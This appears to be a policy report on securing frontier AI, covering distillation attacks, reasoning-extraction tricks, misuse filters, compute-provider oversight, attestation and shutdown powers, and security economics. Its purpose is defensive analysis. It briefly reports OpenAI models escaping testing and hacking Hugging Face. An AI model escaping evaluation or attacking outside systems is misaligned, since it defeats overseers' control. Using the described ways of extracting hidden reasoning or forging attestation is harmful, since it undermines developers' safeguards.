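Datacenter protection was irrelevant to this case because the weights did not have to move. The servers accept requests from a vendor's environment as legitimate, run the approved software, and return genuine answers. Attestation would confirm that the right chips were running the right code, and a few people's use would stay far below a bandwidth limit. A fully isolated network like the SL5 design would have blocked the outsiders, but also the vendor. More useful protections would have been logins tied to named people and approved devices, short-lived passwords, and monitoring of what each vendor does with the model.

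The developer can end this kind of misuse by cancelling the outsiders' access, which leaves them with only the answers they saved. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5.

Stolen access can still be harmful. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A separate group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its hacking tools whenever security software detected them.

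### Identity checks and usage limits

The simplest product safeguard is to check who the users are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies it accuses of distillation buy access through resellers that open large numbers of accounts under false identities. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on student, start-up and security research accounts, which fraudsters had used most. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some within two hours of an attack starting.

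Banning accounts works poorly when they are easy to replace. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some copiers don't open accounts and instead buy conversations that resellers have saved, possibly without their customers' knowledge.

Usage limits have a similar weakness. At Alibaba's peak, 3 million daily exchanges from 3,500 accounts came to about 860 per account, which might stand out. But the campaign Anthropic described in June averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, if every account was active throughout, and many office workers send as many. A limit low enough to stop such a campaign would make the product useless to ordinary customers, and a copier could get around it by opening more accounts.

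Detection therefore depends on patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of near-identical requests. Even these patterns can be hard to see when real people wrote the requests. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. This exposed names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users, so this kind of distillation harms people who have nothing to do with either developer.

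### Hiding the reasoning

A developer can also make each answer less useful to someone trying to copy the model. It can show customers a summary of the model's reasoning, or none, and keep the full version on its servers. In August 2026 Anthropic added a feature called preserved thinking. Customers who opened accounts after August 31 to use the newest models through its programming interface cannot edit the record of an earlier conversation. Editing that record had been one way to expose hidden reasoning. Older models also cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.

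A second layer looks for requests meant to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Two classifiers, models that sort requests into acceptable and suspicious, run in sequence and wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep sending such requests face stricter limits, and since September 24 they have been charged for blocked requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The figure measures reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the distillers it knows about, so the figure would miss any campaign that has learned to avoid detection. Even a 99% cut may also leave enough data to train on. If Alibaba's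 151 million exchanges fell by 99%, 1.5 million would be left, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment. Exchanges may not fall as fast as reasoning tokens, though a copier would have to discard many of those left.

The three agencies suggest a more covert defence, in which the developer subtly alters its answers when it suspects distillation. A copier who doesn't notice may train on bad data and waste computing power. But this could also harm customers whom the developer suspects by mistake, because they may rely on a slightly worse answer, whereas after a refusal they could complain or go elsewhere.

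### Filters on dangerous requests

Filters against misuse work much like the classifiers that protect reasoning. They check requests and answers for forbidden content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested such filters with 10,000 artificial requests written to get around a model's safeguards. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a refusal rate of only 0.05% on real traffic.

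Even at such a low rate, most of the people a filter blocks can be innocent. Suppose a service receives 100 million honest requests a day and 100 from people trying to build a weapon. A filter that catches 96 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the honest ones will stop about 50,000 honest requests, or more than 500 for each dangerous one. Distillation is much more common, so an alarm about it is far more likely to be correct. With 3 million distillation requests a day and the same honest traffic, if a filter caught 90% of the hostile requests and wrongly blocked 0.1% of the honest ones, about 96% of the requests it blocked would be hostile. A developer could reasonably restrict an account after a few distillation alarms, but a single weapons alarm is poor evidence against a user.

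Filters are also less effective when the harm does not show in the text. Anthropic describes a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The deception was telling users that the people were real, and a filter that reads one message at a time would not detect that.

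This problem is harder in biology. Anthropic found state-supported researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Its filter let most of this work through because it was designed to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that when a user's intentions are unclear, no filter can both allow the useful work and prevent the harm. It wants to offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. The main protection for these uses would then be the customer's identity, which resellers disguise as part of their service.

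### What each company builds and what they share

Every developer that sells a leading model needs its own account checks, classifiers and investigators. Some of this work is hard for developers to share, because a classifier that detects attempts to extract Claude's reasoning may need retraining for a model that reasons in another format, and each developer sells to different customers under different rules.

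Different developers often face the same adversaries, though. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the advisory describes companies that switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks them. Two developers may each pay investigators to uncover the same reseller network. Each may also see too little of the network to recognise a campaign, especially if it buys some of its access through cloud companies, which do their own customer checks.

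Companies therefore share information about attackers more readily than they share their defences. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators, such as attackers' network addresses, to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In the dating case it gave details to the developers whose models had produced pictures and suggested replies, and to Apple and Google, which had carried the apps in their stores. The three agencies want developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records routinely. Kratsios's memo promised companies the government's intelligence on distillers, though Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry China's AI companies.

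A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on April 22 would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Sanctions could deter a company that wants foreign customers or investors, but would matter less to one that sells mainly in China.

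Sharing also can't force a careless developer to act. If a competitor offers a similarly strong programming model with fewer checks, a copier can target that one instead of the best-protected one. Anthropic said it published its methods partly for this reason, and urged other developers to adopt defences. But a developer that does so gives up revenue from the customers it turns away.

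## Which safety rules can be enforced from the datacenter

A developer with weak safeguards can ignore its competitors' advice, but it can't train or run a large model without a datacenter. If it rents one, the compute provider could refuse service until it follows certain rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments enforce rules through compute providers, much as they already make banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. Providers would have four jobs: securing models, keeping records of who uses their machines, verifying what customers tell regulators, and cutting off customers who break the rules. The last three depend on how much a provider knows about the work its machines do.

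### What a compute provider can see

Providers collect a lot of information for billing and maintenance, but they design their services so that they normally can't inspect customers' code or data. The first two columns of the table follow Heim and colleagues. The third shows what the provider can probably still see when the customer uses confidential computing.

| Information | Ordinary rental | With confidential computing | Rules it could support |
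|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, network addresses | Visible, but customers can fake much of it | No change | Identity checks, sanctions |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Visible and very hard to fake | No change | Reports and limits based on the amount of computing |
| Power use, volume of traffic between machines | Visible | Mostly visible | Telling training from inference |
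| Activity inside each chip | Visible with monitoring tools that some providers use | Largely hidden | Telling training from inference more precisely |
| Code, training data, requests, answers | Not normally inspected | Encrypted | Rules about content or purpose |

A datacenter provider can tell that a customer used 20,000 chips for three months, but not what the resulting model will refuse to do. Electricity use doesn't reveal harmful requests either, because a thousand tokens of advice on making a toxin take about as much electricity as a thousand tokens of cooking advice. Some providers also sell access to finished models and may see the requests, but filtering those requests is a product-level measure.

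### Identity checks and computing budgets

Identity checks should work better for datacenter customers than for chatbot users. The companies accused of distilling Claude hid behind tens of thousands of small accounts, but very few customers need tens of thousands of linked chips, so a provider can investigate each one. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning reports on who ultimately owns a company. A determined state could still set up a convincing front company. It could also split its work among several providers so that none sees the total, so Heim and colleagues want all providers to report in a standard format.

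To estimate how much computing a customer has used, a provider can start from its own bills:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

The true figure is lower because chips rarely run at full speed. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. If 25,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, they need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

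Governments have used the amount of computation in a training run as a threshold for extra scrutiny. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also called for rules requiring US compute providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these rules to cover domestic customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act applies additional requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws put the duties on developers, so enforcement by compute providers remains mostly a proposal.

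It also works less well for companies that own their datacenters. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a company's internal computing too, but then Google, for example, would be checking itself. The same rules would give Google an official reason to ask about the training plans of Anthropic, a competitor that rents its chips. Independent auditors would help in both cases. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests sending them detailed but anonymised usage reports from the largest datacenters. Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run.

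### Telling training from inference

The bill doesn't show whether the chips trained one large model, trained several small ones, or answered customers' requests. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to have a recognisable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, regularly exchange data with each other, and send little traffic to the internet. Six commercial providers told the researchers that companies often already collect this kind of data about chip activity to improve their services.

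The evidence that software can recognise such patterns is encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster reached 95% accuracy at telling apart ten types of model. Separating training from inference is a different task, and Heim and colleagues note that the researchers mostly generated the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial datacenter would have. Even a 5% error rate may be too high. If 1,000 large jobs included ten unreported training runs, a classifier with that error rate would catch nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Customers could also disguise a training run, though doing so would probably slow it down.

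Newer training methods make it even harder to distinguish training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the training is inference.

The datacenter could instead make large training runs physically impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text, but it can't efficiently carry the updates that groups would need to exchange to train a model together. Sending one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model at 10 Mbit/s would take 18.5 days, or 4.4 hours if compressed 100-fold, and a training run normally needs many thousands of such exchanges.

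The same hardware would also slow the theft of weights, and it doesn't require the owner to read anyone's code. But each group of chips could still train on its own. A group of 128 H100s can perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 100 days, which is far too few to build a frontier model but plenty to retrain an existing one without its safeguards. Training methods that need less communication between groups would weaken the limit further.

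A datacenter can also restrict which outside addresses its machines contact. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked the company Hugging Face. Restricting outgoing connections would limit what a model can reach in such a case.

### Checking work that the owner cannot read

Confidential computing protects a tenant's secrets, such as a developer's model weights, from the datacenter owner, but it also prevents the owner from checking how the tenant uses the machines. With NVIDIA's chips, the owner also loses some performance-monitoring tools that could help distinguish training from inference.

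Attestation offers a possible way out, because a chip can prove what software it loaded without revealing the data. An oversight scheme could work in four steps:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a small monitoring program, and the regulator inspects its code.
2. The developer runs the program inside the encrypted environment, where it can observe the model's work.
3. The program releases only a narrow result, such as the number of training operations or confirmation that a misuse filter checked every request.
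4. The chip signs a report that links the result to the approved program, and the regulator checks the signature.

Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for testing a model. Only code that both sides have approved can run, so the developer and the tester can keep the weights and the questions secret from each other. Attestation can also show that the tested model is the one customers use. A regulator still has to judge whether the test is any good, because attestation doesn't show that, just as proof that a filter ran doesn't show that it blocks the right requests.

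The greater difficulty is that attestation normally protects a tenant from the datacenter's owner, but oversight requires it to protect the regulator from both the tenant and the owner, who may be working together or be the same company. They also have all the time and physical access they need. TEE.fail showed that attestation reports can be forged with equipment costing less than $1,000, and a developer facing the loss of a valuable model could afford much more. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

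The same weakness affects proposals for chips that prove their location. A chip would sign replies to servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Someone who extracted the signing key could answer from a different machine, and the chip itself could be anywhere.

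Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so the owner has to account for almost all of its computing time. Suppose a datacenter has 10,000 H100s and its owner can account for 90% of their use over a year. The other 10% is 8.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% of peak speed. That is too little for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, but enough for one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

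A regulator could check the owner's records by repeating part of a declared job in another datacenter that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", and thieves could also steal weights or training code from it. They see more promise in attaching a separate secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job or control which other chips it connects to. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimate engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

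Most of the other methods reviewed need years of research. Until those are ready, inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check cables. This takes no new technology, but developers and governments would have to let the inspectors in.

### Computing thresholds and better training methods

Most of these schemes assume that dangerous models need a lot of computing to train. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, counts a model as a frontier model only above 10²⁶ operations, so a model can advance the frontier without counting as a frontier model under the law.

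Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. The table assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, and that chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| Years after the first such model | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
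| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |

A government can watch the few sites with 29,000 linked chips much more easily than all the sites with 360. Belfield acknowledged that this kind of regulation would be much harder to justify if training methods improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. The post notes that they include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not simply leave out a large part of the training. One proposed agreement would make all progress in training methods public, on the theory that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use it. If much smaller clusters are enough, secret projects become easier and a pause can't last as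 long.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and that the strongest may have used more computation. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. This is a fair defence of monitoring in the short term, though it rests on guesses. The defence is weaker for later years, because another threefold gain in efficiency would bring the requirement well below the threshold.

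The type of training matters too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that OpenAI's o1 gained its reasoning ability from additional training that took less than 10% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4o. If such training keeps adding so much ability for so little computing, a model could far exceed the abilities a threshold was meant to capture while using a fraction of the computing.

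Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. Many of them will probably be far from the frontier by then, but their developers would still have to do the paperwork.

Thresholds may still be useful for deciding which models to examine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that models exceeding a threshold should undergo tests and risk assessments to determine what safeguards they need. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Since a threshold that is too high misses dangerous models, while one that is too low wastes some of the examiners' time, regulators should probably set it low and keep the first examination short.

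Kaplan discusses an alternative measure, pretraining loss, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It shows how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so it reflects better methods as well as more computing. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A compute provider can't work out the loss from a bill or a power meter, because calculating it requires the model itself. The developer would have to report the figure or let someone test the model. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure abilities that the model gains through reinforcement learning.

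### Open-weight models and hidden purposes

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A compute provider may be able to detect the original training run, but it loses most of its influence over how people use the model once the weights are public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H100s. Many ordinary businesses rent or own such servers, and smaller models run on a laptop.

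A government could forbid providers from hosting a particular model, but providers would have trouble recognising it. Heim and colleagues found that providers can't enforce rules about individual models without looking at customers' code or data. A user could also avoid the ban by buying a server or renting one in another country, so Heim and colleagues say the success of their whole scheme depends on many countries joining. Rules on large training runs can delay the release of a dangerous open-weight model, but datacenter rules can do little once the weights are public.

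Even when a model never leaves its owner's datacenter, the harm from a request may depend on who sends it and why. A security tester and a criminal may send the same request to find a flaw in a company's website. The dating-app fraud described earlier would have appeared in a datacenter's usage records as only a modest amount of inference. The company that runs the product can at least compare accounts, ask customers for evidence of their work and read suspicious conversations.

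### Shutting a model down

An emergency shutdown requires much less knowledge of what a model is doing. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended giving the state the power to order one, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have to prepare verified procedures for containing and stopping their models. If a developer refused to comply or lost control of its systems, the compute provider could cut off the machines.

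Providers can easily suspend a whole account, but suspending one model within it is harder. If a developer runs ten models on rented servers, an order to stop one could take down all ten. The developer could prevent this by registering which machines run which model, and attestation could confirm the register. The order would also have to reach every provider that hosts the model, which for Claude means at least Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A remote shutdown system would need strong protection, because an intruder who took control of it could disable a service that millions of people use.

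The same recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. A provider would struggle to enforce such a cap from usage data, because the work would probably look like ordinary AI research, with many small experiments and a model writing code. A limit on the developer's total research computing would be easier to check, but it would also restrict experiments directed by people, including safety research.

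A shutdown also works only on copies that the authorities know about. If someone steals a model's weights, the stolen copy can keep running even after the developer and its compute providers switch off every machine they control. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about monitoring inference, and suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a datacenter and monitoring that datacenter closely.

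## Which level gives more protection for the money

Once a model is stolen, no later rule can control it, so preventing theft deserves a large share of any security budget. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues for concentrating the most ambitious spending on protecting the weights of the most capable models in the datacenters that hold them.

### The case for weights first

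Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the essay in early 2025. He half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts most of their reasons. AI companies depend on software and hardware from many suppliers, their staff resist even routine precautions, and people who change jobs take secrets with them. He expects that protecting a large part of a company's algorithmic secrets will cost too much.

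His case for protecting weights anyway has four steps:

1. A company can lock its weights away and still sell their output.
2. Stolen methods are of little use without enough chips, and chips are easier to control than ideas.
3. Some weights will always be worth protecting, such as those that cost billions of dollars or those trained on very sensitive data.
4. Every leading developer has this problem, so companies and governments can share the cost of solving it.

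The goal is to make stealing a model much more expensive than building one. Brundage would invest first in confidential computing and in open-source software that lets staff query and fine-tune a model but not copy it.

His best analogy is with the private keys that underpin secure websites. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, and the companies that hold the most important ones keep them in vaults. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the most important keys are offline most of the time and lesser keys are used day to day, whereas a model's weights are used for every answer. However, weights are much larger than keys, so a limit on outbound bandwidth protects them much better than it protects keys.

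One objection is that an attacker can distill the model instead, though Brundage answers that a distilled copy will sometimes not be good enough. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection. It considers a future in which training stays at about GPT-4's scale while developers use 100 times more computing to answer requests. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which the paper says falls about fourfold a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in a year and about $6 million in two. The thief would also have to pay for the computing used to answer requests.

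This is a good argument about a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, but a weaker one about an intelligence agency that wants to run a few thousand copies to search for software flaws. Stealing the weights also gives a thief the benefits of the developer's unpublished training methods, which the thief might be unable to reproduce at any price.

Others doubt that the datacenter can be made secure at all. IAPS points out that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so any plan that assumes they can't get in through the datacenter is optimistic. But waiting for better technology is also risky. AI Lab Watch, which follows companies' safety policies, says that strong security is not yet necessary but that a company cannot just start operating at SL5 when the need arises. Published company plans reach only SL3 or SL4. Brundage, in *Why Security Comes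 First*, adds that AI may eventually automate much of safety research, while new chips and buildings will still take longer to produce than the time between model generations. These long lead times are a reason to start with the datacenter even if other measures are equally useful.

### How much a company should spend

Economists have a standard way to decide how much to spend on protecting information. In the model of Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The chance that an attempt succeeds is v before any new spending and S(z, v) after the company spends z. The company should choose the z that maximises

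(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

It should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

As an illustration, suppose that an attack on a developer is certain, has a 20% chance of success, and would cost the developer $1 billion if it succeeded. The expected loss is $200 million. Suppose also that security spending works according to one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, with z in millions of dollars:

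S = v ÷ (1 + z/50)

The best amount is then $50 million, which halves the risk to 10%. Another $50 million would lower it to 6.7%, but that would save the developer only $33 million.

Now suppose the theft would also cost everyone else $9 billion, for example because a hostile state could use the model for cyberattacks. The total loss would then be $10 billion, and the best amount for society would be about $266 million in security spending, which lowers the risk of theft to 3.2%. The developer has no financial reason to spend that much, and spends less than a fifth of it.

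This gap is a familiar problem. The textbook chapter *Economics* says that researchers began to realise around 2000 that many security failures came more from wrong incentives than from technical errors. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that private companies may rationally underinvest in security because others bear part of the damage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives an example from AI. If a foreign power hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Brundage adds that a developer with poor security might never discover a theft, or might keep it out of the news.

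The 37% figure is a poor guide for frontier models. Maryland Smith (2026), the University of Maryland's business school, still presents it as a general limit. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss, even though all the original assumptions hold. After relaxing one technical assumption, he found cases where it approaches 100%. Gordon and Loeb also say that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, and the theft of a frontier model could involve both.

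The paper also finds that a company may do better to spend most on information of medium vulnerability, because the most vulnerable information may be extremely expensive to protect. A training trick that hundreds of people know and can explain in a sentence is close to the most vulnerable extreme, while terabytes of weights on a few guarded machines are nearer the middle. The paper is not about AI, but its reasoning supports Brundage's choice of target.

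### Weak links and attackers who give up

A rival state may be satisfied with the weights of any one leading developer, so a company's own spending does not settle how safe the technology is. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, drew on 1983 work by Jack Hirshleifer to describe three ways in which separate efforts can combine. His example is a city that defends itself with walls:

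- **Total effort.** Everyone works on one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
- **Weakest link.** Each person builds a section, and attackers enter at the lowest one.
- **Best shot.** There are several walls, and only the highest matters.

Theft from developers with similar models is a weakest-link problem. In Varian's analysis, the participant with the least to gain from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. The others have no reason to do more, because attackers would still target the least secure developer. If participants' costs differ, adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

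A datacenter design that all developers use is closer to total effort, since when one developer improves it, the rest benefit. Total effort has a different weakness, because most participants leave the work to whoever has the most to gain. A shared design therefore needs someone to pay for it. If developers build separate defences, someone has to enforce a minimum level of security instead.

Varian also found that a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it fell below a set standard of care, can produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. Making companies pay for every failure does not in general do so, which supports using common security standards. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared such standards with voluntary approaches in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, drawing on expert interviews and seven compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear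 power, chemicals and health care. They judged that mandatory government standards would give the most security and impose the heaviest burden on industry, while self-regulation would be cheap and uneven. IAPS adds that a standard would let companies prove their security to customers, investors and insurers, who might then reward it.

Attackers also respond to costs. In Varian's simplest model of a contest, the attacker gives up if

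defender's cost of effort ÷ value of preventing the theft < attacker's cost of effort ÷ value of the theft

Suppose a unit of effort costs both sides the same and the theft is worth $3 billion to a state. A developer that counts only its own $1 billion loss has less at stake than the attacking state, so the state keeps attacking. The state gives up if a government funds the defence as though it would bear the full $10 billion loss itself. Real contests are more complicated, because attackers often pay less than defenders for the same effort and neither side knows what the other will spend. But the model shows how public money could deter an attack that a company's own spending would not.

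### Five developers compared

The following example compares the levels using illustrative numbers. Nobody has measured the risks in it, and the true figures could be far lower.

If five developers each face a 20% chance per year of theft through the datacenter and a 20% chance of theft through their own staff and networks, and all these risks are independent, each developer has a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of the five loses its weights that year is 89% (1 − 0.64⁵).

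| Measure | Risk for each developer | Chance that at least one loses its weights | Average number of victims | Chance that all five lose their weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 36% | 89% | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| Close the datacenter route for all | 20% | 67% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| Halve both routes for all | 19% | 65% | 0.95 | 0.02% |
| Make one developer perfectly safe | 36% for the other four | 83% | 1.4 | None |
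| Adopt a shared datacenter design with a 20% chance of a fatal flaw | 36% | 74% | 1.8 | 20% |
| Adopt a shared datacenter design with a 5% chance of a fatal flaw | 24% | 69% | 1.2 | 5% |

Making one developer perfectly safe does little, because a thief can go to the other four. Closing the datacenter route gives almost the same protection as halving the risk from both routes, so on these figures there is no special reason to concentrate on the datacenter unless it is cheaper.

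Two assumptions in the example could change that result, in opposite directions. The first is that attackers don't change their plans. If closing the datacenter route makes them put more effort into bribing staff and stealing passwords, the risk from bribery and stolen passwords might rise from 20% to 30%. The chance of at least one theft would then be 83%, and most of the benefit would disappear. This shift in effort is the main danger in neglecting the developer level.

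Many thefts that begin with staff would still have to pass through the datacenter's network, but the example also treats the two routes as completely separate. If closing the datacenter route also blocked half of the thefts that begin with staff, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 41%, much lower than with any measure in the table. Brundage's case is strongest when the routes overlap in this way, but it depends on the developer keeping every copy of the weights behind the same barrier, and it covers only weights, not training methods or distillation.

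### When everyone shares the same flaw

In the table's fifth row, all five developers use one datacenter design. There is a 20% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that exposes all of them, and each still has a separate 20% risk through its staff. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8⁵, or 74%. This is better than 89%, but no developer is safer than before, and the average number of victims is still 1.8. The thefts are concentrated in fewer years, and in one year out of five all five developers lose their weights.

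Which result matters more depends on what the attacker wants. If the five models are about equally good, a state that steals one gains little from stealing the other four, so the chance of at least one theft matters more. The shared design lowers that chance, and would still do so unless the chance of a fatal flaw rose above 67%. If each model is separately valuable, for example because it contains a different customer's secrets, the average number of victims matters more. The shared design lowers that number only if its flaw is less likely than the 20% risk it replaces.

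Sabotage reverses the first conclusion. A country can manage if one of five AI services fails, because customers can move to the others, but it would be in serious trouble if all five stopped on the same day. The last column of the table therefore matters most, and a common design raises the risk from 0.6% to 20%.

Security specialists call a population of computers with the same software a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Dan Geer and other researchers warned in 2003 that the dominance of Microsoft's software had created this risk. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The Council of Economic Advisers noted that shared vulnerabilities spread breaches across companies in ways that are hard to predict.

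A shared design is also a more attractive target, since finding one flaw gives an attacker access to five companies. But five companies together can pay for far more testing than any of them would alone. If the extra testing lowered the chance of a fatal flaw to 5%, the shared design would protect against theft better than five separate ones by every measure except the chance of losing everything at once.

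Because developers already share many chips and cloud companies, the 0.6% figure for separate designs is probably too low.

Using different designs gives more protection within a site than between sites. If five developers each choose a different design, a thief who needs only one model can target the weakest. If each site instead uses two different barriers in sequence, the thief has to defeat both. If each barrier has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only 4% of the time. The SL5 draft pairs encryption devices for this reason. Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to use a range of suppliers where feasible.

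### What the protection costs

A datacenter design has a large one-time cost that developers can share. To use invented figures, suppose that designing and testing a weight enclave costs $500 million, and that installing it costs another $100 million per developer. Five developers that share the design pay $1 billion in total, while five that each develop their own pay $3 billion. Sharing doesn't reduce the cost of staff vetting in the same way, because every developer has to keep checking its own employees. If that costs each developer $50 million a year, the five would spend $2.5 billion over ten years.

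Few organisations have published cost estimates. IFP's proposal, by the team behind RAND's study of securing model weights, says that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". The government would own the facilities and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with some national laboratories. The estimate covers building whole facilities, so the extra cost of security should be much smaller.

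As a rough calculation, suppose the facilities for all five developers cost $20 billion and security accounts for a fifth of that, or $400 million a year over ten years. In the worked example, closing the datacenter route prevents an average of 0.8 thefts a year, so each prevented theft costs $500 million. That is more than the reported training cost of either model in RAND's 2024 study, so a developer concerned only with replacing its model might refuse to pay, but a government that expects each theft to do billions of dollars of damage should be willing to. If the initial risks are 2% instead of 20%, each prevented theft costs about $4 billion and the decision is much closer.

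Delay can cost as much as construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late, for any reason, would cost a 100-megawatt datacenter in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost is proportional to time, three extra months to install shielding and get it approved would cost about $125 million. IAPS says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. Companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on datacenters, so a common design is worth most if it is ready before they start building.

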